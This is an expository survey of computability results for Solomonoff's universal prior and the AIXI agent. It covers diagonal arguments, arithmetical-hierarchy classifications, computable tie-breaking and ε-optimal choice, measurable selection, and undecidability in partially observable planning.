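To prove that M is not computable, Leike and Hutter build a sequence by always choosing the next symbol that M makes less likely. Suppose an algorithm could compute M to any accuracy. It could then compute M(1|z) = M(z1)/M(z), the probability that 1 follows the string z.

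We can build a sequence one symbol at a time. At each step, we estimate M's probability that the next symbol is 1, to within 0.1. If the estimate is above 1/2, we make the next symbol 0, and otherwise we make it 1. We use an estimate because an exact comparison with 1/2 might never finish. The chosen symbol always has probability at most 0.6, so M gives the first t symbols a probability of at most 0.6ᵗ, which shrinks to zero as t grows.

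But an algorithm produced this sequence, so the sequence has a program. If that program is 1,000 bits long, M must give every opening segment a probability of at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. After 1,357 symbols, 0.6ᵗ is smaller than 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. This contradiction shows that M is not computable.

The proof uses only dominance, so it rules out every computable prior that dominates all computable measures. For each computable forecaster, there is a computable sequence that it never learns to predict, even though a forecaster built for that sequence would predict it perfectly.

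### Putnam's argument against a universal learning machine

Hilary Putnam had published an argument of this kind in 1963 against the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who wanted to define the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis. Putnam set two conditions for such a definition. First, if a computable pattern is true, the probability that its next instance will fit must eventually rise above 1/2 and stay there. Second, the definition must be computable, at least in the weak sense that, for any true computable pattern, one can compute how many more confirming instances would raise the probability above 1/2. Putnam proved that no definition of Carnap's kind can meet both conditions.

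Carnap could reply that the first condition is too strong. One of Putnam's patterns was that objects at prime-numbered positions are red, and Carnap answered that no physicist would seriously consider such a law. Putnam thought that existing scientific methods could establish this law, and that an adequate theory of induction must be able to do so too.

Putnam also thought ordinary scientific practice could meet both conditions. Scientists can use the earliest proposed hypothesis that agrees with the data, and if someone proposes the true one, they will eventually settle on it. Sterkenburg (2018), in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, replies that this method depends on where the hypotheses come from. No algorithm can list all the computable hypotheses and nothing else, so a supply that is sure to include the true one is incomputable. A Bayesian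 with the same supply could give each hypothesis some prior probability and do just as well. This reply seems right, and it means Putnam's conflict affects every method of prediction, not only Carnap's. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, find a similar conflict for probabilities of arithmetical sentences.

Solomonoff's theory, which Leonid Levin made rigorous around 1970, avoids this problem by weakening the second condition. Sterkenburg compares this with a standard step in computability theory. Given any computable list of functions that always return a number, we can construct a function missing from the list by adding 1 to the i-th function's output on input i. If the functions can run forever, this construction can fail, because there may be no output to add 1 to. An algorithm can list all the functions of this wider kind, and a universal machine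 can run any of them. Similarly, no computable measure dominates all computable measures, but some lower semicomputable semimeasures dominate all lower semicomputable semimeasures, and M is one of them.

### Four versions of the prior

One of two common ways to deal with the missing probability is to normalise M, which divides that probability between the possible next symbols in proportion to their existing probabilities. Suppose M assigns probability 0.5 to x, 0.3 to x0 and 0.1 to x1. After x, M predicts 0 with probability 0.6 and 1 with probability 0.2, and the remaining 0.2 is the probability that nothing more appears. Normalising raises the two predictions to 0.75 and 0.25. Normalised M is never smaller than M, so it keeps the guarantees.

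The measure mixture instead excludes every input on which U prints only finitely many symbols. The remaining weight on each string equals the sum of the weights on its one-symbol extensions, but the total weight is less than 1. Dividing by this total gives the normalised measure mixture.

Leike and Hutter place all four versions in the arithmetical hierarchy:

| Version | Probability of a string | Probability of a continuation, given the string so far |
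|---|---|---|
| M | Σ₁ (lower semicomputable), not computable | Δ₂ (limit computable), neither Σ₁ nor Π₁ |
| Normalised M | Δ₂, neither Σ₁ nor Π₁ | Δ₂, neither Σ₁ nor Π₁ |
| Measure mixture | Π₂, not Δ₂ | Δ₃, neither Σ₂ nor Π₂ |
| Normalised measure mixture | Δ₃, neither Σ₂ nor Π₂ | Δ₃, neither Σ₂ nor Π₂ |

Normalising M turns it into a probability measure, but the result is no longer lower semicomputable. The probabilities of all strings of a given length now sum to one, so subtracting lower estimates for the other strings from one would give an upper estimate for x. If normalised M were lower semicomputable, it would therefore be computable, and the sequence that defeats M rules this out too.

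### Why predictions from M are only limit computable

To predict, the reasoner needs the conditional probability M(xy)/M(x), where x is the string so far and y is a possible continuation. An algorithm can approach both numbers from below, but the ratio of its estimates can rise or fall. Suppose the programs that have printed x so far have a total probability of 1/4, and half of this comes from programs that went on to print y, so the ratio is 1/2. If another program, with probability 1/8, prints x and then something other than y, the ratio falls to 1/3. If a further program with probability 1/8 prints xy, the ratio returns to 1/2.

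The estimates still converge, because some program prints x and the denominator therefore has a positive limit. This makes the conditional probability limit computable.

Leike and Hutter proved that the conditional probabilities of M are not lower semicomputable. Sterkenburg later found a simpler proof, essentially Putnam's original argument, and Leike adopted it in his thesis. If an algorithm could approximate these probabilities from below, then whenever the probability of a 1 is above 1/2, the algorithm would confirm this in finite time.

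An algorithm starts a sequence by searching for a run of ones after which M gives another 1 a probability above 1/2. The search must succeed because the sequence of all ones is computable, so M eventually predicts it. The algorithm writes that run, adds a 0, and repeats the process from there without end. Since the whole sequence is computable, M should eventually give every next symbol a probability close to 1. But M gives each of the infinitely many 0s a probability below 1/2.

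The division causes no difficulty here, because every finite string has positive probability under M. Unlike the distributions in the examples by Ackerman and colleagues, M is already incomputable before any evidence arrives. A machine with a halting oracle could compute M and then divide as usual.

### No level has a universal forecaster

M is a lower semicomputable semimeasure that dominates every other one, which suggests a defence of Solomonoff induction. If the lower semicomputable semimeasures represent all possible methods of prediction, then M is a possible method and, up to a constant loss, as good as any other.

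Sterkenburg rejects this because a method of prediction must supply conditional probabilities, and those of M are not lower semicomputable. If we widen the class to all limit-computable forecasters, it includes M, but M is no longer the best. For any limit-computable forecaster, a machine with a halting oracle can build a sequence that the forecaster never learns, by always choosing a symbol the forecaster gives probability at most 1/2. This sequence is limit computable, so another forecaster in the class predicts it perfectly. With stronger oracles, the same argument works at every level of the arithmetical hierarchy.

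In *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors*, Hutter (2003) compared seven classes of measures and semimeasures, asking for each of the 49 pairs whether one class contains a member that dominates everything in the other.

In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) says that M could just as well be called unsatisfactory on both of Putnam's conditions as the best available compromise between them. Anyone using M must also decide when to stop improving an estimate and make a prediction. A computable stopping rule gives a computable forecaster, which can't be universal, and nobody can follow an incomputable rule.

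If we drop the demand for computability altogether, Sterkenburg sees a weighted average of all computable measures as a simpler choice. This average also converges to the truth for every computable source, and it is a genuine probability measure. M has the advantage of being lower semicomputable, but loses it as soon as the reasoner conditions on anything.

These objections don't affect M's guarantees, and M still converges to the true probabilities for every computable source. They do refute the stronger claim that M is the best method in a natural class that includes M itself.

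### Removing the programs that stop printing

The measure mixture is harder to compute than M. To decide whether to keep an input, we would need to know whether U prints forever on it, meaning that for every length there is a step at which the output is that long. This is a Π₂ statement, like "program n halts on every input".

An algorithm can try to approach the measure mixture by summing M over all length-n continuations of x. As n grows, this sum falls towards the right value because it excludes more of the programs that stop printing. But for each n, the algorithm can approach the sum only from below, so one limit is nested inside another.

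Leike and Hutter show that on some universal machines no method can avoid this. They choose a set of whole numbers that is Π₂ but not Δ₂, such as the set of n for which program n halts on every input. For each n they define a program pₙ that first prints n + 1 ones and then a zero. In this example, pₙ next runs program n on the inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on, printing another zero each time a run halts. If program n halts on every input, pₙ prints forever. Otherwise pₙ eventually reaches a run that never halts and prints nothing more.

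They then build a universal machine U′ with three kinds of input:

- After n + 1 ones and a zero, U′ runs pₙ.
- After 00, it runs U on the rest of the input.
- After 01, it does the same but flips every symbol of the output.

When n = 3, the strings to compare are 11110 and 00001. Inputs that begin with 00 or 01 contribute equally to both strings, because each output has a bit-flipped copy with the same probability. The only other contribution comes from p₃, which runs with probability 1/32 and prints 11110. The measure mixture includes this contribution only if p₃ prints forever. So 11110 is more probable than 00001 by exactly 1/32 if program 3 halts on every input, and otherwise the two are equally probable.

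If the measure mixture were limit computable, an ordinary machine could compare its current estimates for the two strings and, whenever they differ by more than 1/64, guess that program 3 halts on every input. The guesses would settle on the right answer, and the same method would work for every n. But the set of programs that halt on every input is not limit computable, so the measure mixture on U′ isn't either. For M the difference is 1/32 whether or not program 3 halts on every input, because p₃ always prints 11110 before it can get stuck.

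### How much depends on the universal machine

The results for M and normalised M hold for every universal machine. For the measure mixture and its normalised form, Leike and Hutter prove the upper bounds for every universal machine, but the lower bounds only for machines built like U′.

A theorem in *Random numbers as probabilities of machine behaviour* (Barmpalias, Cenzer and Porter, 2016) removes this restriction in one case. When any universal monotone machine reads coin flips as input, the probability that its output is infinite is algorithmically random even relative to the halting problem. No machine with a halting oracle can compute such a number, so it is not limit computable. The measure mixture gives this probability to the empty string, since every output begins with the empty string. The measure mixture is therefore not limit computable on any universal machine.

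The argument doesn't extend to the normalised measure mixture, which always gives the empty string probability 1. It doesn't extend to the conditional probabilities either, because the total cancels when we divide. The lower bounds for these still rely on specially chosen machines.

*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) distinguishes three meanings of "universal". The strictest requires a machine to imitate every other machine, as U does. A weaker one requires only that the machine's semimeasure dominate all the others, and the weakest requires only that the machine can print every string. A machine that copies its input meets the weakest requirement but predicts poorly. It gives a string of n zeros probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the next zero always has probability 1/2, however many came before.

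The guarantees of M depend only on dominance, but results about randomness may depend on full imitation. Barmpalias and colleagues cite an example involving machines that halt with a finite output. Every fully universal machine of this kind has a random halting probability, but one machine that meets a weaker standard of optimality has a halting probability that is a rational number.

A bad choice of machine can also make the error bound arbitrarily large. Young considers a reasoner that averages over a list of machines that includes all the universal ones, and learns from a set of sequences how much weight to give each machine. Without any data, the possible averages are exactly the Solomonoff priors of single universal machines, so averaging doesn't remove the choice of machine, and the prior remains lower semicomputable. When the weights change with the data, they stay lower semicomputable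 only if the reasoner doesn't rescale them to add up to 1, since rescaling requires division.

Young's proof of the equivalence is nonconstructive. It depends on the position of a particular prior in an infinite list. That position always exists, but there is no general way to find it.

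## Can the best action be picked by a computable rule?

Even if an agent knows the expected value of every action, choosing the best one is difficult when actions may be tied, because equality of real numbers is undecidable.

### Two actions that may be tied

Suppose action A is worth 1/2 and action B is worth 1/2 + d, where d depends on a program p. If p halts at step t with output 1, d is 2⁻ᵗ. If p halts at step t with any other output, d is −2⁻ᵗ, and if p never halts, d is 0. Both values are computable, because running p for n steps gives B's value to within 2⁻ⁿ.

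No algorithm picks a best action for every p. Suppose an algorithm R did. Then we could write a program D that runs R on D's own text, since a standard construction gives a program access to its own text. If R picks B, D halts with output 0, which makes B worse than A. If R picks A, D halts with output 1, which makes B better than A, so R picks the worse action in both cases.

The two actions are not tied in this case, since D halts. But R also has to answer when there is a tie, so it can't wait for a difference to appear. R's mistake loses very little value, because D halts only after running R to the end. If R takes a million steps, the two values differ by less than 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰.

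The proof requires d to take both signs. If d were never negative, the agent could always choose B and never be wrong. The choice would again be uncomputable if the agent had to choose A in every tie, because it would then choose B exactly when p halts.

Leike and Hutter break ties between actions with a fixed order of preference, to bound how hard the choice is to compute. Their policy takes an action if it is strictly better than every action earlier in the order and at least as good as every later one. Some optimal policy is therefore at most one level above the values in the arithmetical hierarchy. If the values are computable, the policy is limit computable.

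If the agent may break ties either way, it needs slightly less power than it would take to solve the halting problem. Any wrong choice can be detected in finite time, so the rules that choose correctly for every program form an effectively closed set. By the low basis theorem of Jockusch and Soare, one of these rules is low. Such a rule is incomputable, but it is too weak to solve the halting problem.

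### Settling for nearly the best

An agent that accepts a small loss can choose between two actions by a computable rule. To come within ε of the best value, it computes each action's value to within ε/3 and takes the action with the higher estimate. The two errors add up to at most 2ε/3, so the agent loses no more than that.

Losses add up when the agent acts repeatedly, so it has to divide its margin, for example by allowing ε/2 for the first action, ε/4 for the second and so on. It also has to stop looking ahead at some point. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and each counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, everything after the first 51 steps makes up less than 0.5% of the largest possible total. An agent with finitely many actions and observations can search all possibilities up to that point. Leike and Hutter conclude that ε-optimal policies are computable when the agent knows the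 environment, and the environment's probabilities and the discounting are computable. (AIXI, which has to learn its environment, is harder to compute.)

The ε-optimal choice depends on which program the agent uses to estimate the actions' values. Suppose actions A and B are both worth 1/2. One program estimates A at 0.501 and B at 0.499, so the agent picks A. Another program estimating the same values errs in the opposite direction, and the agent picks B.

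No cleverer method avoids this, because a rule that depended only on the two numbers would be a computable function of real numbers and therefore continuous. A continuous function with only two possible outputs cannot switch between them as its inputs vary, so the rule would pick the same action whatever the values were.

Leike and Hutter make the choice unique by rounding values to a grid of fractions. Their definition of a computable value lets an algorithm decide whether the value exceeds a given fraction. An algorithm that has only approximations of the value can't always decide this, so values at the edges of the rounding intervals cause the same problem as ties.

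The same gap between values and choices appears in ordinary optimization. *Iterative Optimization of Multidimensional Functions on Turing Machines under Performance Guarantees* (2025) explains that a single algorithm can compute the minimum value of any computable continuous function on a suitable region. If the function reaches its minimum at only one point, that point is also computable. But *Computability of Optimizers* (2023) presents problems, including portfolio optimization and linear programs, whose optimal value is computable although no algorithm can find or even approximate an optimal solution.

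For example, an investor divides a dollar between an asset that returns 1 and another that returns 1 + d, with d as before. The best possible return is the larger of 1 and 1 + d, which is computable. Unless d is 0, the best split puts the whole dollar in one asset, so even a rough approximation of that split would show which asset is better. The investor can still compute a split whose return is within ε of the best, but that split may be far from every optimal one.

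### Choosing an action in every state

When an agent's state can vary continuously, like the position of a robot, a policy has to choose an action for uncountably many states. Let F(x) be the set of best actions in state x. The axiom of choice provides a function that picks one member of each F(x), but this function may be too irregular to have an expected payoff. The expected payoff is an integral over states, which requires the policy to be measurable. A policy is measurable if, for every open set of actions, the set of states where it picks one of those actions has a well-defined probability.

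Measurable selection theorems prove that such policies exist. A "selection theorem" in this sense is about choosing points from sets, and has nothing to do with the theorems of the same name about the internal structure of agents. Kazimierz Kuratowski and Czesław Ryll-Nardzewski proved the best-known one, which makes three assumptions:

- The actions form a complete metric space, and some countable list of actions r₁, r₂, … comes arbitrarily close to every action.
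- Every F(x) is non-empty and closed.
- For every open set U of actions, the states x for which F(x) has a member in U form a measurable set.

The theorem then gives a measurable function f with f(x) in F(x) for every x.

The proof builds f by successive approximation. If the actions are the numbers from 0 to 1, the proof can start with f₀(x) = 1/2 for every state x. At stage n, fₙ(x) is the first action on the list that lies within 2⁻ⁿ of some member of F(x) and within 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾ of fₙ₋₁(x).

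Suppose F(x) contains only 0.3 and 0.8, and at stage n we go through the multiples of 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ in increasing order. The choices are 0, 0.125, 0.1875, 0.25, 0.28125 and so on, converging to 0.3. In general, each fₙ is measurable because it takes countably many values, each on a measurable set of states. *Measures and all that* (2014) notes that a pointwise limit of measurable functions is measurable. The limit lies in F(x) because F(x) is closed.

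To find the first suitable action, the construction must rule out every earlier action on the list, so it has to decide exactly whether the distance from rᵢ to F(x) is less than 2⁻ⁿ. *On constructive extractability of measurable selectors of set-valued maps* (Osinenko and Streif, 2024) illustrates the difficulty with the overlapping intervals [0, 1/2] and [1/4, 1]. The proof has to replace them with non-overlapping pieces, such as [0, a] and (a, 1], but no algorithm can decide for every real number in [0, 1] which piece contains it.

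Osinenko and Streif give a constructive version for maps F that meet two conditions. The distance from any action to F(x) must be computable, and the regions where the actions on a finite grid are close to F(x) must cover all states except a set of arbitrarily small total size. Their algorithm finds a selection to any accuracy outside a small set of states. In a test with a simulated three-wheeled robot, it took about half an hour to reach an accuracy of 1/16. If the set of optimal actions doesn't meet the conditions, they suggest using the set of ε-optimal actions instead.

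### How dynamic programming uses selections

Dynamic programming finds the best policy from the value V(x) of being in each state, which satisfies

V(x) = max_u [ r(x, u) + γ ∫ V(y) p(dy | x, u) ],

where r(x, u) is the reward for action u, γ is the discount factor, and p gives the probabilities of the next state. If rewards are bounded and γ is less than 1, applying the right-hand side repeatedly to any bounded continuous guess converges to V, provided that the rewards and transition probabilities vary continuously and the actions form a compact set. Under the same conditions, the sets of best actions meet the assumptions of the selection theorem, which then provides a measurable optimal policy.

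Without continuity, there may be no such policy. There is a Borel subset A of the unit square such that every x has some y with (x, y) in A, but no Borel function picks such a y for every x. A Borel set is one that can be built from open sets by countably many set operations. *Some Notes on Standard Borel and Related Spaces* (2008) cites David Blackwell, who developed the theory of discounted dynamic programming on general state spaces in the 1960s, for this example.

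We can turn this into a decision problem by letting an agent observe a state x, choose an action y, and receive a reward of 1 if (x, y) is in A and 0 otherwise. Every state has an action with reward 1, but every Borel policy yields 0 in some state. So no Borel policy is ε-optimal in all states when ε is below 1.

Blackwell's positive result shows that once the distribution of the starting state is fixed, some policy is nearly optimal for it. Dimitri Bertsekas and Steven Shreve instead allowed universally measurable policies in their 1978 book on stochastic control. For any probability distribution over states, such a policy agrees with some Borel policy except on a set of probability zero. Bertsekas and Shreve used a theorem of Yankov and von Neumann, which provides universally measurable selections, to prove that policies exist that are ε-optimal in every state. The proofs don't provide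 an algorithm for finding them.

### What an algorithm needs to know about the set

Whether an algorithm can choose a point from a set depends on what information it has about the set. *Overt choice* (2019) studies the case where the set is closed and an algorithm can list the open sets that contain at least one of its points. In a complete metric space with computable distances, the algorithm can pick a small ball from this list, then a much smaller one inside it, and so on, until the balls shrink to a point in the set. This resembles Kuratowski and Ryll-Nardzewski's construction, except that the algorithm takes the first suitable ball it finds, so the point it reaches depends on the order of the list.

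If an action's value is less than ε below the best, computing both values closely enough will confirm this. An algorithm can therefore list the open sets that contain ε-optimal actions. It can also confirm that an action is worse than the best, but it cannot confirm that an action is exactly optimal.

If the actions form a compact space, knowing which actions to exclude is still useful. A problem is weakly computable if an algorithm can solve it with one use of weak König's lemma. *Weihrauch Degrees, Omniscience Principles and Weak Computability* (2009) shows that this is possible exactly when an algorithm can describe a compact set of correct answers by excluding everything outside it. Exact optimal choice from a compact set is therefore limit computable when the values are computable.

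Without compactness there is no such guarantee. The hardest choice problem for complete computable metric spaces is to find an infinite sequence of whole numbers that avoids a given list of forbidden opening segments. According to *Weihrauch Complexity in Computable Analysis*, the functions that an algorithm can compute with one such choice are exactly the effectively Borel measurable functions. Some of these lie beyond the arithmetical hierarchy, so a proof that a measurable policy exists gives very little information about how hard the policy is to compute.

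### Planning without seeing the state

So far the values have been computable, but an agent that can't observe its state may be unable to compute even these. Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003), in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, consider a planner that knows only the probabilities of being in various states. They prove that no algorithm can decide, for every probabilistic planning problem and every threshold, whether there is a plan whose probability of success exceeds the threshold.

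In the simplest case, the agent receives no observations, so a plan is a finite sequence of actions. There are finitely many states, and for each action a matrix M of fractions gives the probabilities of moving between them. If π is the starting distribution, f marks the goal states with 1 and the others with 0, and λ is the threshold, the question is whether some sequence of actions satisfies

πᵀ M₁ M₂ … Mₘ f > λ.

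This is the emptiness problem for probabilistic finite automata, which is undecidable. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable* (Rote, 2024) traces the first proof to Masakazu Nasu and Namio Honda in 1969. The problem remains undecidable with only two actions and transition probabilities of 0, 1/2 and 1, and also for one fixed system with 11 states in which only the starting distribution varies.

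A later proof by Anne Condon and Richard Lipton uses machines whose only memory is two counters, which is enough to carry out any computation. The agent's actions record a run of such a machine, with each counter value written as a string of identical symbols. The environment has to check this record with only finitely many states, so it can't count the symbols, but it can use coin flips.

Suppose it needs to compare the lengths i and j of two strings. One test is to pick one of the strings at random and flip two coins for each of its symbols. The coins all land heads with probability (4⁻ⁱ + 4⁻ʲ)/2. Another test is to flip one coin for each symbol in both strings, and these coins all land heads with probability 2⁻⁽ⁱ⁺ʲ⁾. The two probabilities are equal if i = j, and otherwise the first is at least 1.25 times the second. If the agent repeats the record many times, this difference can expose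 a false record.

Rote explains that, in this construction, if the machine halts, some sequence of actions succeeds with probability above 1 − ε. If it doesn't halt, every sequence succeeds with probability below ε, where we can choose ε as small as we like. An algorithm can approach the best success probability from below by trying longer and longer sequences, but with ε = 0.1, no algorithm can estimate this probability to within 0.4 in all cases.

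Letting the agent accept a small loss therefore no longer makes its choice computable. Suppose it first chooses between a sure payoff of 1/2 and entering one of these planning problems, where success pays 1. The planning problem is worth more than 0.9 if the machine halts and less than 0.1 if it doesn't. A rule that always came within 0.3 of the best value would have to enter exactly when the machine halts, so it would decide the halting problem.

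Discounting makes the value computable again, because rewards after N steps can change the total by at most γᴺ·R/(1 − γ), where R is the largest reward in absolute size. So Madani and colleagues extend their undecidability result to approximation only for undiscounted objectives. For discounted rewards, they still prove that no algorithm can always decide whether some policy's value exceeds a threshold.

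Latha, Žikelić and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs*, bring together results for expected reward under partial observation, including cases where an adversary chooses the transition probabilities from a given range:

| Objective | Can an algorithm approximate the best value to any accuracy? | Can it decide whether that value exceeds a threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward over a fixed number of steps | Yes | Yes |
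| Discounted reward over an infinite future | Yes | No |
| Total or average reward over an infinite future | No | No |

In the discounted case, an algorithm can confirm that the value exceeds the threshold when it does, but may run forever otherwise. As of October 2026, it was unknown whether an algorithm can decide if the discounted value is at least the threshold, rather than strictly above it. If the agent can observe its state and knows the transition probabilities, a polynomial-time algorithm solves the threshold problem for all the infinite-future objectives in the table.

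## Can AIXI be computed or approximated?

AIXI is an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. It learns about its surroundings using a form of Solomonoff induction and always takes the action with the highest expected reward. No algorithm can compute AIXI, but an algorithm can approach a nearly optimal version in the limit.

### An agent that averages over all environments

At each step t, the agent takes an action aₜ and the environment returns a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation and a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. There are finitely many possible actions and percepts. The history is the sequence of actions and percepts so far, and a policy is a function from histories to actions. A discount function γ gives the reward at step t the weight γ(t). These weights have a finite sum, and Γₜ is their sum from step t onwards.

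An environment ν gives a probability to each string of percepts, given the agent's actions up to that point. AIXI considers every environment whose probabilities are lower semicomputable. Some of these may end, which means that after some step no further percept arrives. They belong to the class for the same reason that Solomonoff's prior includes programs that stop printing: no algorithm can filter them out. AIXI combines all the environments into one universal mixture,

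ξ = Σ w(ν) ν,

where the weight w(ν) is positive for every ν and halves with each extra bit in the shortest program for ν. The mixture is itself lower semicomputable.

After a history h of t − 1 steps, the value of a policy in the environment ν is

V(h) = (1/Γₜ) Σ_{k≥t} γ(k) Σ rₖ ν(eₜ…eₖ | h, aₜ…aₖ).

The inner sum runs over all possible percepts from step t to step k, and the policy chooses the actions. AIXI is any policy with the highest possible value in ξ after every history. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over environments with these weights, though it doesn't earn the most reward in every environment.

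### Rewards received before the environment ends

This formula counts every reward the agent receives, even if the environment ends later. Leike and Hutter call it the recursive value, because it can also be written as the next reward plus the value of what follows:

V(h) = (1/Γₜ) Σ [γ(t) rₜ + Γₜ₊₁ V(h aₜ eₜ)] ν(eₜ | h, aₜ).

Hutter had originally used an iterative value,

W(h) = (1/Γₜ) lim_{m→∞} Σ [γ(t) rₜ + … + γ(m) rₘ] ν(eₜ…eₘ | h, aₜ…aₘ).

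The iterative value weights the whole sum of rewards by the probability that the environment is still running at step m. As m goes to infinity, only histories that continue forever contribute to the value.

The recursive and iterative values agree in an environment that never ends, but can rank actions differently in one that may end. Suppose action α gives a reward of 1 and ends the environment, while action β gives a reward of 0.01 and the environment continues forever with no further reward. The recursive value is higher for α. The iterative value of α is 0, because no history that starts with α continues forever, so an agent that maximises the iterative value takes β and gives up almost all the available reward.

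### Where the agents fall

Leike and Hutter classify three agents. AIMU knows its environment, which is computable and never ends. AINU also knows its environment, but this one is only lower semicomputable and may end. AIXI doesn't know its environment and uses ξ instead. Leike and Hutter (2017), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, give these levels:

| Agent | Value | Optimal policy | ε-optimal policy |
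|---|---|---|---|
| AIMU | Either | Δ₂ | Δ₁ (computable) |
| AINU | Recursive | Δ₃, Π₂-hard | Δ₂, Σ₁-hard |
| AIXI | Recursive | Δ₃, Σ₁-hard | Δ₂, Σ₁-hard |
| AINU | Iterative | Δ₄, Σ₃-hard | Δ₃, Π₂-hard |
| AIXI | Iterative | Δ₄, Π₂-hard | Δ₃, Π₂-hard |

The Δ levels are upper bounds, and the other entries are lower bounds. Anyone who could consult a Σ₁-hard policy could decide which programs halt, and access to a Π₂-hard policy would let them decide which programs halt on every input. The lower bounds for AINU hold in specially built environments, and those for AIXI hold on specially chosen universal machines.

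This journal version, published in 2018, merges two papers from 2015. It repairs the definition of an environment and a proof about the iterative value, after Daniel Filan and Manlio Valenti pointed out problems with them. The levels stayed the same. (The 2015 paper on AIXI uses the letters V and W the other way round.)

The iterative value adds no computational difficulty if the agent has a finite lifetime of m steps, since survival beyond step m no longer matters. For any one lifetime, the best policy is a finite table, so some program prints it. The 2015 paper therefore analyzes how hard it is to find the best policy for every m with a single method.

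### Why AIXI is not computable

Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI is incomputable on every universal machine. If an algorithm computed one of AIXI's optimal policies, we could build an environment μ that runs this algorithm alongside the agent. μ would give a reward of 0 as long as the agent takes the actions the algorithm outputs, and 1 at every step once the agent does anything else.

This environment μ is computable, so it has some positive weight w(μ) in the mixture. AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own policy, so the value it expects from continuing falls towards 0. Because μ has assigned probability 1 to every percept so far, its weight has not fallen below w(μ), and deviating is worth at least w(μ). Eventually the value of continuing drops below w(μ), so the supposedly optimal policy is no longer optimal.

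However, the gain from deviating may be tiny. If the program for μ is long, w(μ) is far below any ε we might care about, so this proof doesn't rule out a computable ε-optimal policy.

### Approaching a nearly optimal AIXI

To show that an ε-optimal AIXI is limit computable, Leike and Hutter first multiply the optimal value by Γₜ ξ(h), where ξ(h) is the probability of the percepts so far. This removes the division from the formula, leaving a sum of rewards weighted by probabilities, with the best action chosen at each step.

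An algorithm can approach this quantity from below by looking m steps ahead and using its current lower estimates of ξ. Because rewards are never negative, improving the estimates or looking further ahead never lowers the result. The divisor Γₜ ξ(h) is positive and also lower semicomputable, so the ratio is limit computable, like the conditional probabilities of Solomonoff's prior.

The machine now has a converging estimate for each action, but it can't just take the action with the highest current estimate, because if two actions tie, their estimates may keep switching order forever. Leike and Hutter's method of rounding values to a grid also avoids this problem. Alternatively, the machine can keep its current choice until another action's estimate is more than ε/2 higher.

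With this rule, the choice eventually stops changing. Once every estimate is within ε/8 of the true value, each switch improves the true value by at least ε/4, so only finitely many switches remain. The final choice has a true value within 3ε/4 of the best. The machine uses smaller margins at later steps to keep a policy's total loss below ε.

On some universal machines, no algorithm can do better than this. Leike and Hutter construct an environment that behaves like ξ until the agent has observed a certain number of ones followed by a zero, where the number of ones encodes a program. After that, action α gives a reward of 1/2 at every step. Action β gives a reward of 1 at every step if the program halts, and otherwise the environment ends.

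The proof uses a universal machine whose mixture gives this environment four times the weight of the original ξ, so ξ can't change which action is better. The better action's value is higher by at least 1/8, so any policy whose value is within 1/9 of the best takes β if and only if the program halts. On such a machine, an ε-optimal AIXI with a small enough ε is exactly as hard to compute as the halting problem.

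### What conditioning on survival costs

A machine with a halting oracle can compute the recursive value to any accuracy by ignoring rewards far in the future. This doesn't work for the iterative value, because the environment may end at any later step, and then the rewards already received no longer count.

Leike and Hutter use this to make an ε-optimal policy solve a harder problem. Action α again gives 1/2 at every step. After action β, the environment runs program n on the inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on, and gives a reward of 1 each time a run halts. If a run never halts, the agent receives no further percepts.

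Under the iterative value, choosing β is worth 1 if program n halts on every input and 0 if it fails to halt on even one. An agent that chooses well must therefore determine which programs halt on every input, which no limit-computable policy can do. Under the recursive value, a failure to halt on a late input barely lowers the value of β, because the rewards already received still count.

### How hard are AIXI's ties?

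Exact optimality adds a level because the agent may have to recognise a tie. Leike and Hutter prove that this extra level can be unavoidable for AINU if the agent breaks ties by a fixed order of preference. In their environment, action β gives a reward of 1 at every step. Action α does the same if program n halts on a hidden, randomly drawn input i, and otherwise the environment ends. The two actions are tied exactly when program n halts on every input, so an agent that prefers α in ties takes α in exactly those cases.

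An agent that preferred β could always take it, so the difficulty in this environment comes from the tie-breaking rule.

The construction doesn't carry over directly to AIXI because the mixture ξ also contains every other environment, and their contributions would generally break an exact tie. This leaves a gap between the bounds for the recursive value. An optimal AIXI is at most Δ₃, but the lower bound is only Σ₁-hardness, which is compatible with limit computability. According to the journal version's abstract, AIXI is not limit computable, but the paper's theorems prove this only for the iterative value, on specially chosen machines.

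The answer may depend on how often AIXI faces a tie between actions. Leike and Hutter ask whether some universal mixture produces infinitely many ties under the iterative value, and whether some mixture produces only finitely many. If a mixture produced only finitely many ties under the recursive value, an optimal AIXI would be limit computable. A program could store an action for each tied history, and for every other history its value estimates would eventually show which action is best.

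### Death or ignorance

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) suggest that when an environment ends, the program has only stopped making predictions. Researchers often interpret the ending as the agent's death. Under Wyeth and Hutter's interpretation, the missing probability could belong to any continuation, and the mixture represents a set of probability distributions.

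They evaluate a policy by its Choquet integral, which here is the lowest expected utility over the distributions in this set. If rewards are never negative and can be 0, the worst continuation gives no further reward, so the Choquet integral equals the recursive value.

The two can differ when every reward is positive. In one of their examples, action 1 safely gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives 2, but each time it has a 1/2 chance of ending the environment before the reward arrives. With rewards weighted by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, always taking action 1 is worth 1, and always taking action 2 has a recursive value of 2/3. Under the Choquet integral, the agent still receives at least 1 at every step after the predictions stop, so always taking action 2 is worth 4/3 and becomes the better policy.

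Wyeth and Hutter also replace the sum of rewards with more general utility functions. They require these functions to be continuous, because otherwise an optimal policy may not exist. For example, if an agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step t is worth 1 − 1/t, the agent always does better by waiting one more step. With continuity, a compactness argument proves that an optimal policy exists.

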